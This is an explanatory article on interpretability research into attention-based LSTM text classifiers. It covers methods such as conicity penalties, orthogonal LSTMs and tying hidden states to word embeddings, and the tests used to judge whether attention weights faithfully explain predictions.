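# Changing models and their training to make attention weights faithful explanations

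## Why were attention weights a doubtful explanation in the first place?

Many language-processing neural networks use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different places in a text. The network computes an attention weight between 0 and 1 for each position in the text, and the weights add up to 1. It then forms a weighted sum of what it has computed at each position and passes that sum to its later layers. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the mechanism in 2014 for machine translation. It improved accuracy and soon spread to most other language tasks.

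Attention weights were also attractive because neural networks are hard to inspect, and the weights gave each word a number that looked like a record of how much the model had relied on it. Researchers began to print texts as heat maps, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest colour, and to offer the maps as explanations, such as that the model judged a review negative because of the word "waste". In 2019 several researchers tested such explanations and found them unreliable. Others then tried to change the models, or how they trained them, to make the explanations reliable. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists some early proposals, including guiding the attention during training, making it sparse, and adding a training objective for individual words.

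### The attention classifier

Most of this work studies one fairly small model, which assigns a text a label such as "positive" or "negative" in five steps.

An embedding table turns the word at position t into a vector eₜ. Every occurrence of a word starts from the same vector, whatever surrounds it. An encoder then turns the T embeddings into T hidden states, one per position:

h₁, …, h_T = Enc(e₁, …, e_T)

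The encoder is usually a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries a running vector from each position to the next. A bidirectional LSTM does this once in each direction, and hₜ joins the two running vectors at position t. Each hidden state can therefore contain information from any word in the text.

Next the model gives each hidden state a score. In the "additive" version the score is

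uₜ = vᵀ tanh(W hₜ + b)

where the matrix W and the vectors v and b are learned parameters. The "dot-product" version uses a single learned vector q and computes uₜ = q · hₜ / √m, where m is the number of entries in a hidden state. If the task involves a second text, such as a question about a passage, the score also depends on a vector for that second text. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

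αₜ = exp(uₜ) / Σₛ exp(uₛ)

Softmax never produces an exact zero, so every position keeps at least a sliver of weight. The weighted sum of the hidden states is the context vector, and a linear classifier makes the prediction from it alone:

c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ  and  ŷ = σ(θ · c + d)

Here θ and d are learned, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number z, called the logit, into a probability. Training adjusts all the parameters together so that the predicted labels match the correct ones, but it does not reward the model for attention weights that explain its predictions.

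Because the weights add up to 1, the last step can be rearranged. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, write the logit as a weighted average of logits for the separate positions:

θ · c + d = Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ + d)

Each bracket is the logit the model would produce if position t had all the attention. In the following example, the text is "a dull film", each hidden state has two entries, θ = (−2, 1), d = 0, and ŷ is the probability that the text is positive. The table gives invented numbers for two models with the same attention weights. The hidden states within the "blended" model are similar to one another, while those within the "separated" model are not.

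| | a | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Blended model: hidden state | (1.0, 0.3) | (1.2, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.2) |
| Blended model: logit of the position alone | −1.7 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Separated model: hidden state | (0.1, 0.2) | (1.7, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| Separated model: logit of the position alone | 0.0 | −3.3 | 0.1 |

In the blended model, the context vector is about (1.16, 0.14), the logit is −2.17 and ŷ is 0.10, a confident "negative". The separated model also outputs 0.10. Both models would produce the same heat map, with "dull" in the darkest colour.

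If we now move the weights so that "a" gets 0.67, "dull" gets 0.24 and "film" gets 0.09, the separated model's output rises from 0.10 to 0.31, while the blended model's output rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. The blended model's output hardly depends on which word gets the attention, so the heat map is a poor guide to why the model predicted "negative".

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

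*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Suppose a model that sorts short biographies by profession has learned from unbalanced training data to rely on the words "he" and "she". If it labels a biography "nurse", most readers would find a heat map that highlights "patients" and "ward" plausible, but the map would not be faithful, because it doesn't show what the model relied on. A heat map that highlights "she" would be faithful but implausible to most readers, since few would accept a pronoun as a reason for the label.

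A misleading attention map is not hard to produce. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models on gender-biased data and penalized attention to the gendered words. The models kept using those words, but the words no longer showed up in the attention map, and people who looked at the maps wrongly thought the models were unbiased.

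Ordinary attention can also be implausible as an explanation, even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) added up the attention that a standard LSTM classifier paid to each part of speech. In Yelp reviews, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention but made up only 11.0% of the text.

Jacovi and Goldberg are most worried about explanations that persuade and mislead. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows the model's reasoning. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by judging which explanations seem right. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model works, so they can only report whether the explanation sounds convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg also do not accept that some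 models are interpretable by design. Attention had that reputation, which they treat as a claim that still needs testing. They want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and some input will always expose the difference.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the attention weights of the classifier described above agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. Agreement was weak. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights as different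 as possible from the originals that kept the prediction the same. One negative review scored 0.01 whether the attention was on "waste" or on "was". There were exceptions, notably in hospital records, where a few words strongly signal diabetes and moving attention away from them did change the output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently ran removal tests. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the most heavily weighted sentence left the decision unchanged in more than 84% of test documents on each of four datasets. They then removed items one after another, starting with the highest weights. For ten of their 16 models with encoders, an order based on gradients changed the decision with fewer removals than the order based on attention weights in over half of the test documents.

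Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the substitute weights. A model learns its attention parameters together with all its others, so weights that an experimenter picks separately for each text do not come from any trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter were able to train whole models that copied the original predictions with different attention, though the weights were less extreme. They also gave the original LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.753 with those weights, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, and 0.404 with equal weights. The learned weights therefore contained useful information about the words. But on some news datasets, a model with equal weights did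 nearly as well as one with learned attention, and they saw no point in looking for explanations there. They added that a second possible explanation does not refute the first, and concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on which kind one wants, plausible or faithful.

### Two diagnoses

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Two accounts of why attention weights can fail as explanations have guided much of the work on repairing attention.

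Mohankumar and colleagues blame similar hidden states. A context vector is an average of hidden states, so if they all point in nearly the same direction, every average of them does too. The classifier then receives almost the same input whatever the weights are. This happens in the blended model from the example, and real LSTMs tend toward it. Across the datasets in the study, their conicity, the average cosine between the hidden states and their mean, ranged from 0.43 to 0.77.

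A heat map shows the weight of hidden state hₜ over word t, which makes sense only if hₜ mainly represents word t. Tutek and Šnajder argue that training on labels alone does not encourage this. The classifier can discard information that does not help predict the label, and it can store useful information about one word in the hidden states of neighbouring words. When they fed single hidden states to the classifier, they found examples in which nearly every hidden state of an ordinary model, including those for neutral words, gave about the same probability as the full text. The blended model has this fault too. Its hidden state for "a" would on its own give a positive probability of only 0.15, although the word "a" is not negative.

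The two faults often occur together, but they are different. If the encoder of the separated model swapped the hidden states of "dull" and "film", and the attention weights moved with them, the heat map would highlight "film". The hidden states would still be as distinct as before, and the prediction would depend just as strongly on the weights. Serrano and Smith mention that machine translation researchers had seen something similar, with attention landing one word away from where it should.

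Serrano and Smith also have evidence that the encoder is involved. They compared LSTM-like recurrent encoders, which cover the full text, with convolutional ones, which mix in only a couple of neighbours on either side. In the models that attend to words, decisions changed after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoders, and after fewer still with no encoder. Jain and Wallace had already suggested that a complex encoder may entangle the inputs. This evidence doesn't settle which of the two accounts is better, since a wide-reaching encoder could cause both faults.

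### The tests

Researchers judge the repaired models with a small set of tests, most of which go back to the 2019 papers.

The permutation test is the shuffle from the example, done many times. Jain and Wallace keep the hidden states of a text fixed, shuffle its attention weights 100 times, and compare each new output ŷ′ with the original ŷ by the total variation distance:

TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ Σⱼ |ŷⱼ − ŷ′ⱼ|

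The sum runs over the labels. With two labels, the distance is the change in the probability of either one, so the single shuffle above scores 0.03 for the blended model and 0.21 for the separated one. Jain and Wallace report the median over the 100 shuffles. Tutek and Šnajder shuffle the weights throughout a test set and report how far the F1 score drops. They also report the drop when every position gets the same weight, 1/T. With either measure, a larger change means the prediction depends more on how the weights are distributed across positions.

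Erasure of hidden states also leaves the encoder's output alone, but takes positions out of the weighted sum. Serrano and Smith set the weights of the erased positions to zero and rescale the rest so that they again add up to 1:

αₜ′ = αₜ / (1 − total weight of the erased positions)

Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. The experimenter erases positions from the highest weight downwards until the predicted label changes (a decision flip), and records the fraction erased. A low fraction supports the attention ranking. In the separated model, erasing "dull" raises ŷ to 0.52 and flips the decision after one position out of three. In the blended model, erasing "dull" raises ŷ only to 0.13, and erasing "film" as well raises it only to 0.15, so the decision does not flip.

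The fraction means little without a comparison, since some texts contain so much evidence that flipping the decision takes many erasures in any order. Serrano and Smith therefore repeat the procedure with the weights erased in random order, in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and in order of the product of that gradient and the weight. If the last erasure does not flip a decision, they replace the context vector with a vector of zeros, and they exclude texts whose label still does not change.

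Removal of input words happens one stage earlier. The experimenter deletes word t from the text and runs the entire model again, so the encoder computes new hidden states and the attention layer new weights. The importance of the word is the resulting change in the output:

Δₜ = TVD(ŷ(x), ŷ(x without word t))

Jain and Wallace call this leave-one-out and check whether the words with high attention also have a large Δₜ. Other experiments delete words cumulatively, in order of claimed importance, until the model's decision changes. Deleting "dull" removes more information than erasing the hidden state at its position, because the hidden states at other positions may also carry traces of the word.

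Gradient attributions measure importance without deleting anything. The derivative of the output with respect to a word's embedding shows how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in that embedding. The version that Jain and Wallace use amounts to

gₜ = |eₜ · ∂ŷ/∂eₜ|

and they hold the attention weights fixed while computing it. A common variant, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a path from a neutral starting embedding to the real one.

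Comparing the attributions with the attention weights takes one more choice. Jain and Wallace use Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words in a text and, if there are no ties, equals

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Mohankumar and colleagues object that most words in a text have tiny weights, and that the order among these is largely noise. They scale the attributions to add up to 1 and report the ordinary Pearson correlation instead. They add the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions p and q lie from their average m:

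JSD(p, q) = ½ Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ qₜ log(qₜ/mₜ)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when attention and attributions are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. The same model can look better or worse depending on the measure, so τ values from one paper are not comparable with Pearson values from another.

The last two tests apply to rationales, subsets of the words that someone or something has picked out as the reason for a label. To get a rationale from attention, one takes the most heavily weighted words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with rationales marked by people, score a rationale r by what happens to m(x)ⱼ, the probability that the model gives its predicted label j for the text x:

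comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.55 for the review without the rationale, and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the rationale, 0.35, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only the rationale, 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the model relied on those words, and low sufficiency, because it relied on little else. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the rationale suffices.

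The benchmark also measures how much a model's rationales overlap with those people marked. DeYoung and colleagues treat this overlap as evidence only of plausibility, because a model can highlight the same words as a person and still have based its prediction on other words.

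## Does keeping the hidden states apart make attention faithful?

If attention weights explain little because the hidden states are too alike, an obvious fix is to make the hidden states differ. Mohankumar and colleagues tried this with two classifiers, one that changes the arithmetic inside the LSTM and one that keeps an ordinary LSTM but adds a penalty to the training loss. In both, predictions depended much more on the attention weights, and accuracy usually fell only a little. It is harder to show that the weights also point to the right words, because two of the main tests do not depend on which word a hidden state belongs to.

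### Conicity

Both methods aim to lower conicity. If h̄ is the mean of the T hidden states in a text, then

conicity(H) = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. When conicity is high, the hidden states lie in a narrow cone around their mean, and the context vector stays inside that cone whatever the attention weights are.

Suppose a text has two words, with hidden states (0.98, 0.17) and (0.98, −0.17). Both have length 1 and lie 10 degrees from their mean, so their conicity is 0.98. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the context vector is (0.98, 0.14). Swapping the weights moves it to (0.98, −0.14), a shift of 0.28. Now suppose the hidden states are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles and have a conicity of 0.71. The same swap moves the context vector from (0.71, 0.57) to (0.71, −0.57), a shift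 of 1.13, four times as far.

In the example of "a dull film", conicity is 0.996 in the blended model and 0.75 in the separated one. The separated model still scores 0.75 because short texts have high conicity almost automatically. If all the hidden states have the same length ℓ, conicity is |h̄| / ℓ, the length of their mean divided by ℓ. For T such states at right angles to one another, this equals 1/√T, which is 0.58 for three words.

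The same formula gives much lower values for longer texts. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) count an average of 20 words per text in the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), 185 in IMDB, and 2,180 in a set of hospital records about anemia. For these lengths, 1/√T is 0.22, 0.07 and 0.02. Mohankumar and colleagues calculated a baseline from vectors with random directions and got nearly the same values: 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02. Their ordinary LSTM had conicities of 0.68, 0.69 and 0.46. The 0.46 for the anemia records is the lowest of the three, but it is about twenty times the baseline for texts of that length.

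Conicity is still only a rough guide to whether the weights matter. It depends only on the states' directions, so (0.2, 0) and (2, 0) have a conicity of 1, even though moving attention from the first to the second can make the context vector up to ten times longer. The weights can also be irrelevant when conicity is low. The states (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a conicity of 0.20, but if the classifier looks only at the first entry, it receives a 1 from any mixture of the two. Lowering conicity doesn't guarantee a better explanation, so the changed models still have to be tested.

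### Two ways to spread the hidden states

The first changed model is the orthogonal LSTM. At each position, an LSTM updates an internal memory vector, called the cell state, and then computes the hidden state from it. The orthogonal LSTM treats this result as provisional. If ĥₜ is the provisional hidden state and Sₜ is the sum of all the earlier hidden states, the final hidden state is

Sₜ = h₁ + … + hₜ₋₁

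hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ · Sₜ) / (Sₜ · Sₜ)] Sₜ

The subtraction removes the part of ĥₜ that lies along Sₜ. If the earlier states add up to (2, 0) and the provisional state is (1, 1), the final state is (0, 1). Mohankumar and colleagues describe the final state as orthogonal to the mean of the earlier states, which is equivalent because the mean and the sum have the same direction.

The update makes each new state orthogonal to the sum of the earlier states, but not necessarily to each of them. For example, after (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the update would leave (1, −1, 0) unchanged because it is orthogonal to their sum, (1, 1, 0), though not to either vector. This weaker condition is enough to lower conicity. If all the states have the same length ℓ, the squared length of their sum grows by ℓ² at every step, by Pythagoras' theorem, so conicity is again exactly 1/√T. Real hidden states vary in length,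 so in practice conicity matches this value less closely.

The subtraction isn't applied to the cell state, which can still carry information about earlier words along the text even when the hidden states are kept from all pointing the same way.

The diversity LSTM leaves the encoder's arithmetic alone and changes what training rewards:

L = −log p(y | x) + λ · conicity(H)

p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the correct label y for the text x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula in the paper lacks the logarithm, but the conference slides by Mohankumar and colleagues describe the first term as cross-entropy, which has one. They used λ = 0.5 on most datasets, 0.2 on CNN news articles and 0.1 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. When a task involves two texts, such as a passage and a question, the penalty applies only to the passage, because the model computes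 attention over that text.

The orthogonal LSTM's constraint applies at every position. The diversity LSTM can allow some similarity between hidden states to improve accuracy if the task requires it, and Mohankumar and colleagues present it as the more flexible of the two.

### Conicity and accuracy after the change

The experiments cover 12 datasets and four types of task. Eight datasets involve classifying a single text: reviews from SST, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, tweets that may report a drug's side effects, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, and hospital records on diabetes and anemia. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. In the last two datasets, the model answers questions about CNN news articles and about very simple artificial stories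 (bAbI). bAbI has three tasks, in which the answer depends on one, two or three statements in the story.

For comparison, Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with attention. It processes each word separately, so its hidden states contain no context. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the datasets, with conicity in brackets.

| | Context-free MLP | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM |
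|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 80.05 | 81.79 (0.68) | 79.95 (0.20) | 80.05 (0.28) |
| IMDB | 88.29 | 89.49 (0.69) | 88.54 (0.08) | 88.71 (0.18) |
| Amazon | 87.88 | 93.73 (0.50) | 92.90 (0.05) | 93.04 (0.16) |
| Diabetes | 85.39 | 92.31 (0.61) | 91.99 (0.08) | 87.05 (0.12) |
| Tweets | 80.60 | 87.02 (0.77) | 87.04 (0.24) | 83.20 (0.27) |
| SNLI | 75.35 | 78.23 (0.56) | 76.96 (0.12) | 76.46 (0.27) |
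| QQP | 77.78 | 78.74 (0.59) | 78.40 (0.04) | 78.61 (0.33) |
| bAbI 1 | 42.00 | 99.10 (0.56) | 100.00 (0.07) | 99.90 (0.22) |
| bAbI 2 | 33.20 | 40.10 (0.48) | 40.20 (0.05) | 56.10 (0.21) |
| CNN | 37.40 | 63.07 (0.45) | 58.19 (0.06) | 54.30 (0.07) |

Both methods clearly changed the hidden states as intended. The diversity penalty cut conicity by 69% to 93%. On QQP, conicity fell to 0.04, far below the random baseline of 0.30, so the hidden states there point in partly opposite directions and nearly cancel out when averaged.

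The diversity LSTM lost less than two points of accuracy on most datasets. The main exception was the CNN dataset, where accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2%, despite the weaker penalty. The orthogonal LSTM did worse there, at 54.3%, and also lost about five points on the diabetes records and four on the tweets. But on the second bAbI task, its accuracy rose from 40.1% to 56.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues do not explain this gain. They report one accuracy figure per model, without the spread over repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell how dependable the gain is.

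### Do the predictions now depend on the attention weights?

In the permutation test, shuffling the weights barely changed the ordinary LSTM's output on several datasets. The outputs of the diversity and orthogonal LSTMs changed significantly more.

Erasing hidden states gave a similar result. When hidden states were removed in order from the highest attention weight, the ordinary LSTM often lost a large fraction of them before its decision flipped. Either changed LSTM flipped much sooner. In question answering, however, the ordinary LSTM also flipped quickly, because its attention tends to go to the answer words in the passage, and it can't give the right answer without their hidden states. In paraphrase detection, flips came late, which Mohankumar and colleagues attribute to the need to consider the whole sentence.

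These results are good evidence that the ranking of hidden states became more faithful. They are not very surprising, because both methods push the hidden states apart, which is the most direct way to make a weighted average of them depend on its weights. Both tests start from the encoder's finished output, so they cannot measure how much of each hidden state came from the word at its position.

Two further comparisons do reach back to the words. For the first, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to extract a short rationale Z from each text. Its reward was

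R = p(y | Z) − κ‖Z‖

where p(y | Z) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label when it receives only the rationale, ‖Z‖ is the rationale's length, and κ sets the price of extra words. Accuracy on the rationales alone stayed within 5% of accuracy on the full texts. They then added up the attention that each classifier gave to the words in its own rationales.

Across the eight single-text datasets, the diversity LSTM gave its rationales 53.5% more attention on average than the ordinary LSTM did. The share of attention on rationales rose from 0.35 to 0.62 on SST and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the tweets. Without the tweets, the average increase would be about 37%.

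A longer rationale receives more attention even if the attention is spread evenly over the text. On SST the rationales got shorter, from 24% of the text to 17.5%, which makes the result more impressive. On Amazon they grew from 16% to 24%, while their share of the attention rose only from 0.35 to 0.40. Attention per word of rationale fell, so I would not count Amazon as a success on this test.

The other comparison is with gradient attributions, whose Pearson correlation with attention rose by 64.8% on average, again in relative terms. The median increase across the datasets and bAbI tasks is only about 31%. Some of the largest increases came where the ordinary LSTM's correlation was very low, as on QQP (from 0.19 to 0.58) and the second bAbI task (from 0.16 to 0.70). On SNLI the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and with integrated gradients it fell from 0.38 to 0.26. For the tweets, the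 result depends on the measure. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence also rose, from 0.08 to 0.12, which means that the two distributions moved further apart.

Gradients are not a perfect standard either. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them as the explanation. The comparison is still useful here because gradients trace the prediction back to the word embeddings.

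*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) tested whether the conicity penalty made several gradient-based and related methods agree more about which words mattered. It did not test attention weights. With a bidirectional LSTM, the average Pearson correlation between methods rose from 0.65 to 0.90 on SST and from 0.52 to 0.98 on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type, but fell from 0.72 to 0.64 on IMDB. With DistilBERT, a small transformer, the correlation rose on two datasets and hardly changed on the other two.

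The penalty lowered the LSTM's F1 by one to three points. Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 within three points of the original model's on validation data, so a milder penalty might have lowered it less. They also acknowledge that agreement between the methods is limited evidence of faithfulness. It supports the methods only if most of them are close to the truth, and nobody can check that directly.

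### Did the models simply use less context?

The attention may be clearer only because the changed LSTMs learned to ignore context, so that each hidden state contains little information beyond its own word.

The results on SST and IMDB give some reason to suspect this. On SST, the context-free MLP matches the orthogonal LSTM and beats the diversity LSTM by a tenth of a point. On IMDB, both changed LSTMs beat the MLP by less than half a point. The changed models lost most or all of whatever the ordinary LSTM gained from context on these datasets.

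Attention does seem to be more informative when the hidden states contain less context, even without special training. Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the input in order of attention until the model's decision changed. Averaged over five datasets and two kinds of attention, they had to delete 41% of the words with an MLP encoder and 56% with an LSTM. They suggest that attention becomes more important to a model when its hidden states contain less context.

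But this can't be the full explanation. On Amazon, the diversity LSTM beats the MLP by 5.0 points, close to the ordinary LSTM's 5.9, yet the correlation between attention and gradients rises from 0.43 to 0.77. The first bAbI task gives even clearer evidence, because the MLP gets only 42% of the answers right, so the task requires context. The diversity LSTM gets all of them right, yet its correlation with gradients rises from 0.56 to 0.91.

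The orthogonal LSTM loses more performance than the diversity LSTM on some datasets. On the diabetes records, it keeps only about a quarter of the ordinary LSTM's lead over the MLP, whereas the diversity LSTM keeps nearly all of it. Mohankumar and colleagues ran the permutation and erasure tests only on the three LSTMs. Without results for the MLP, it's hard to say how much of the improvement on SST and IMDB could have been achieved by dropping the LSTM altogether.

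### More convincing heat maps

The diversity LSTM's heat maps also look more sensible. The share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp, from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon and from 23.0% to 3.4% on QQP. On the four sets of reviews, attention to adjectives rose by a relative 49% on average. In the other text classification tasks, where topic matters more than tone, nouns received more attention.

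Mohankumar and colleagues then asked 15 computer science graduates to compare the two models' heat maps on 200 examples from each of Yelp, SNLI, QQP and the first bAbI task. For each example, three of the graduates saw the text and both models' predictions and heat maps. They chose the heat map that better explained the prediction, the one that better covered all the necessary words ("completeness") and the one that better left out unnecessary words ("correctness"). They could skip an example if they couldn't decide, and the majority choice counted.

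| Preferred the diversity LSTM | Overall | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| SNLI | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| QQP | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI 1 | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

This is strong evidence of plausibility, at least among computer science graduates, but not of faithfulness, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave. The SNLI results show that plausibility can improve without faithfulness, since people preferred the diversity LSTM's heat maps there even though its attention agreed less well with the gradients.

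The drop in attention to punctuation also concerns plausibility. The LSTM in the paper's equations runs in one direction, so only its last hidden state can contain information from the entire text, and reviews often end with a full stop. If the ordinary model stored a summary of the review in that last state and used it, heavy attention to the full stop would accurately show where the model got its information, even if it looked strange to a reader.

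### Distinct hidden states over the wrong words

Even a model with perfectly distinct hidden states can have a misleading heat map, as the swap of "dull" and "film" suggested. Suppose a review is "awful plot", where the vector (1, 0) stands for "awful" and (0, 1) for "plot", and a bidirectional encoder has learned to store each word in the other word's position. The classifier has θ = (−4, 1) and d = 0, and as before, ŷ is the probability that the review is positive.

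| | Over "awful" | Over "plot" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Logit of the position alone | 1 | −4 |

The context vector is (0.9, 0.1), the logit is −3.5 and ŷ is 0.03. The model correctly classifies the review as negative because of the word "awful", but the heat map shows "plot" in the darkest colour.

The tests on hidden states do not reveal the problem. The two states are at right angles. Swapping the attention weights raises ŷ from 0.03 to 0.62, so the model passes the permutation test. Erasing just the hidden state with the highest weight raises ŷ to 0.73 and flips the decision, so the model also passes the erasure test.

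This holds for other numbers too. Conicity, the context vector and both tests depend only on which weight goes with which hidden state, so moving these pairs to any other positions in the text changes none of the results.

Training doesn't rule out the swap either. Swapping the states changes neither the prediction loss nor the conicity penalty, and the swapped states still satisfy the orthogonal LSTM's constraint. An LSTM that runs only from left to right cannot represent "plot" in its hidden state at "awful", because it has not read "plot" yet. But each of its hidden states can represent the previous word. The state at "plot" would then represent "awful", and the heat map would be wrong in the same way.

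The problem can arise even when a real encoder doesn't swap words this neatly. Bastings and Filippova point out that attention weights apply to representations that may already contain information from other words. A high weight then shows that a hidden state was important, but not which words made it important.

Tests that go back to the input can expose the swap. Suppose the encoder stores a word in its own position when it has no neighbour. If we delete "awful", the remaining word gives ŷ = 0.73 and the decision flips. If we delete "plot", ŷ stays near zero. Gradients give the same answer. With the attention weights held fixed, the derivative for the word at position s is

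∂ŷ/∂eₛ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) Σₜ αₜ (∂hₜ/∂eₛ)ᵀ θ

The sum includes every hidden state that the word influences. "Awful" influences only the state with a weight of 0.9, and "plot" only the state with a weight of 0.1. If we multiply each derivative by the word's embedding and scale the absolute values so they add up to 1, "awful" gets 97% of the importance, although it has only 10% of the attention.

This makes the rationale and gradient results the most informative part of the study by Mohankumar and colleagues. On the eight single-text datasets, the diversity LSTM's attention had correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the gradients, which would be very unlikely if its hidden states routinely represented words other than those at their own positions. The drop on SNLI suggests that keeping hidden states apart is not enough to make each one represent the word at its position. Tutek and Šnajder address this by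 tying each hidden state to that word.

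## Does tying each hidden state to its own word help?

Tutek and Šnajder argue that training on labels alone does not encourage an encoder to keep information about a word at that word's position. An LSTM tends to discard this information, because the gates that control how much memory it keeps at each step are rarely fully open.

They therefore tried several ways of keeping each word's information in its own hidden state. With the most successful one, predictions depended much more on the attention weights, and F1 fell by less than two points. It is harder to show that the highest weights then fall on the right words.

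### Four ways to keep a word in its place

Let rₜ be the output of the LSTM at position t, so that hₜ = rₜ in the ordinary model. The simplest change is to join the word's embedding to this output. A residual connection adds the two vectors instead:

concatenation: hₜ = [rₜ ; eₜ]

residual connection: hₜ = rₜ + eₜ

Both methods make the embedding part of the hidden state, but neither limits what the LSTM adds to it. With concatenation, the classifier's vector θ splits into two parts, and the logit of position t alone is θ₁ · rₜ + θ₂ · eₜ + d. Training can leave θ₂ close to zero, and then the model works as it did before. Tutek and Šnajder use both methods as baselines.

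Their main proposal, tying, penalizes the distance between a hidden state and the embedding of the word at its position:

L = −log p(y | x) + (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

They tried strengths δ between 1 and 30. The subtraction requires vectors of equal size, so the LSTM has 150 entries in each direction, 300 in total, to match the 300-entry embeddings.

Unlike the diversity LSTM's conicity penalty, this penalty can detect swapped hidden states. In the earlier "awful plot" example, suppose the two words have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each hidden state equals its own word's embedding, the penalty is zero. If the encoder swaps them, each hidden state is at a squared distance of 2 from its word's embedding, and the penalty is 2δ.

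The last method adds masked language modelling, a second task in which the model has to restore missing words. Tutek and Šnajder took the idea from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, who had found that transformers trained on this task recover information about each input word in their top layers. The procedure picks 15% of the words at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol. A few become random words or stay as they are. The same encoder processes this altered text x̂ and produces hidden states ĥₜ. The model then gives every word w in the vocabulary the score e_w · ĥₜ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If M is the set of chosen positions, the full loss is

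L = −log p(y | x) − η Σ_{t∈M} log p(xₜ | x̂)

where η sets the weight of the second task. The embedding table doubles as the prediction layer, so the task adds no parameters, and Tutek and Šnajder freeze the table during training. With a separate trainable layer, the model could learn to restore words without hidden states that resemble the embeddings.

This objective is less direct than tying. When the mask hides a word, the encoder can restore it only from the neighbouring words, so the task also rewards moving information between positions.

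### F1 after changing the attention weights

The experiments cover SST, IMDB, AG News (world or business news), 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) and the hospital records on anemia and diabetes. Tutek and Šnajder trained each model five times with additive attention and five times with dot-product attention. They left the diabetes results out of the comparison because so few words signal the diagnosis that every change to the attention weights reduced F1 to zero.

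The table gives average F1 for additive attention, with the drops under uniform and permuted weights in brackets.

| | Average words per text | Ordinary | Tying | Concatenation | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 84.2 (2.8, 5.0) | 83.5 (7.0, 18.0) | 83.7 (1.9, 4.7) | 82.8 (5.9, 15.6) |
| AG News | 31 | 95.9 (2.3, 3.9) | 95.0 (3.3, 14.6) | 95.9 (1.5, 2.6) | 95.2 (1.5, 6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 90.9 (9.8, 14.1) | 91.4 (39.7, 43.2) | 91.3 (25.0, 28.2) | 91.5 (76.3, 66.0) |
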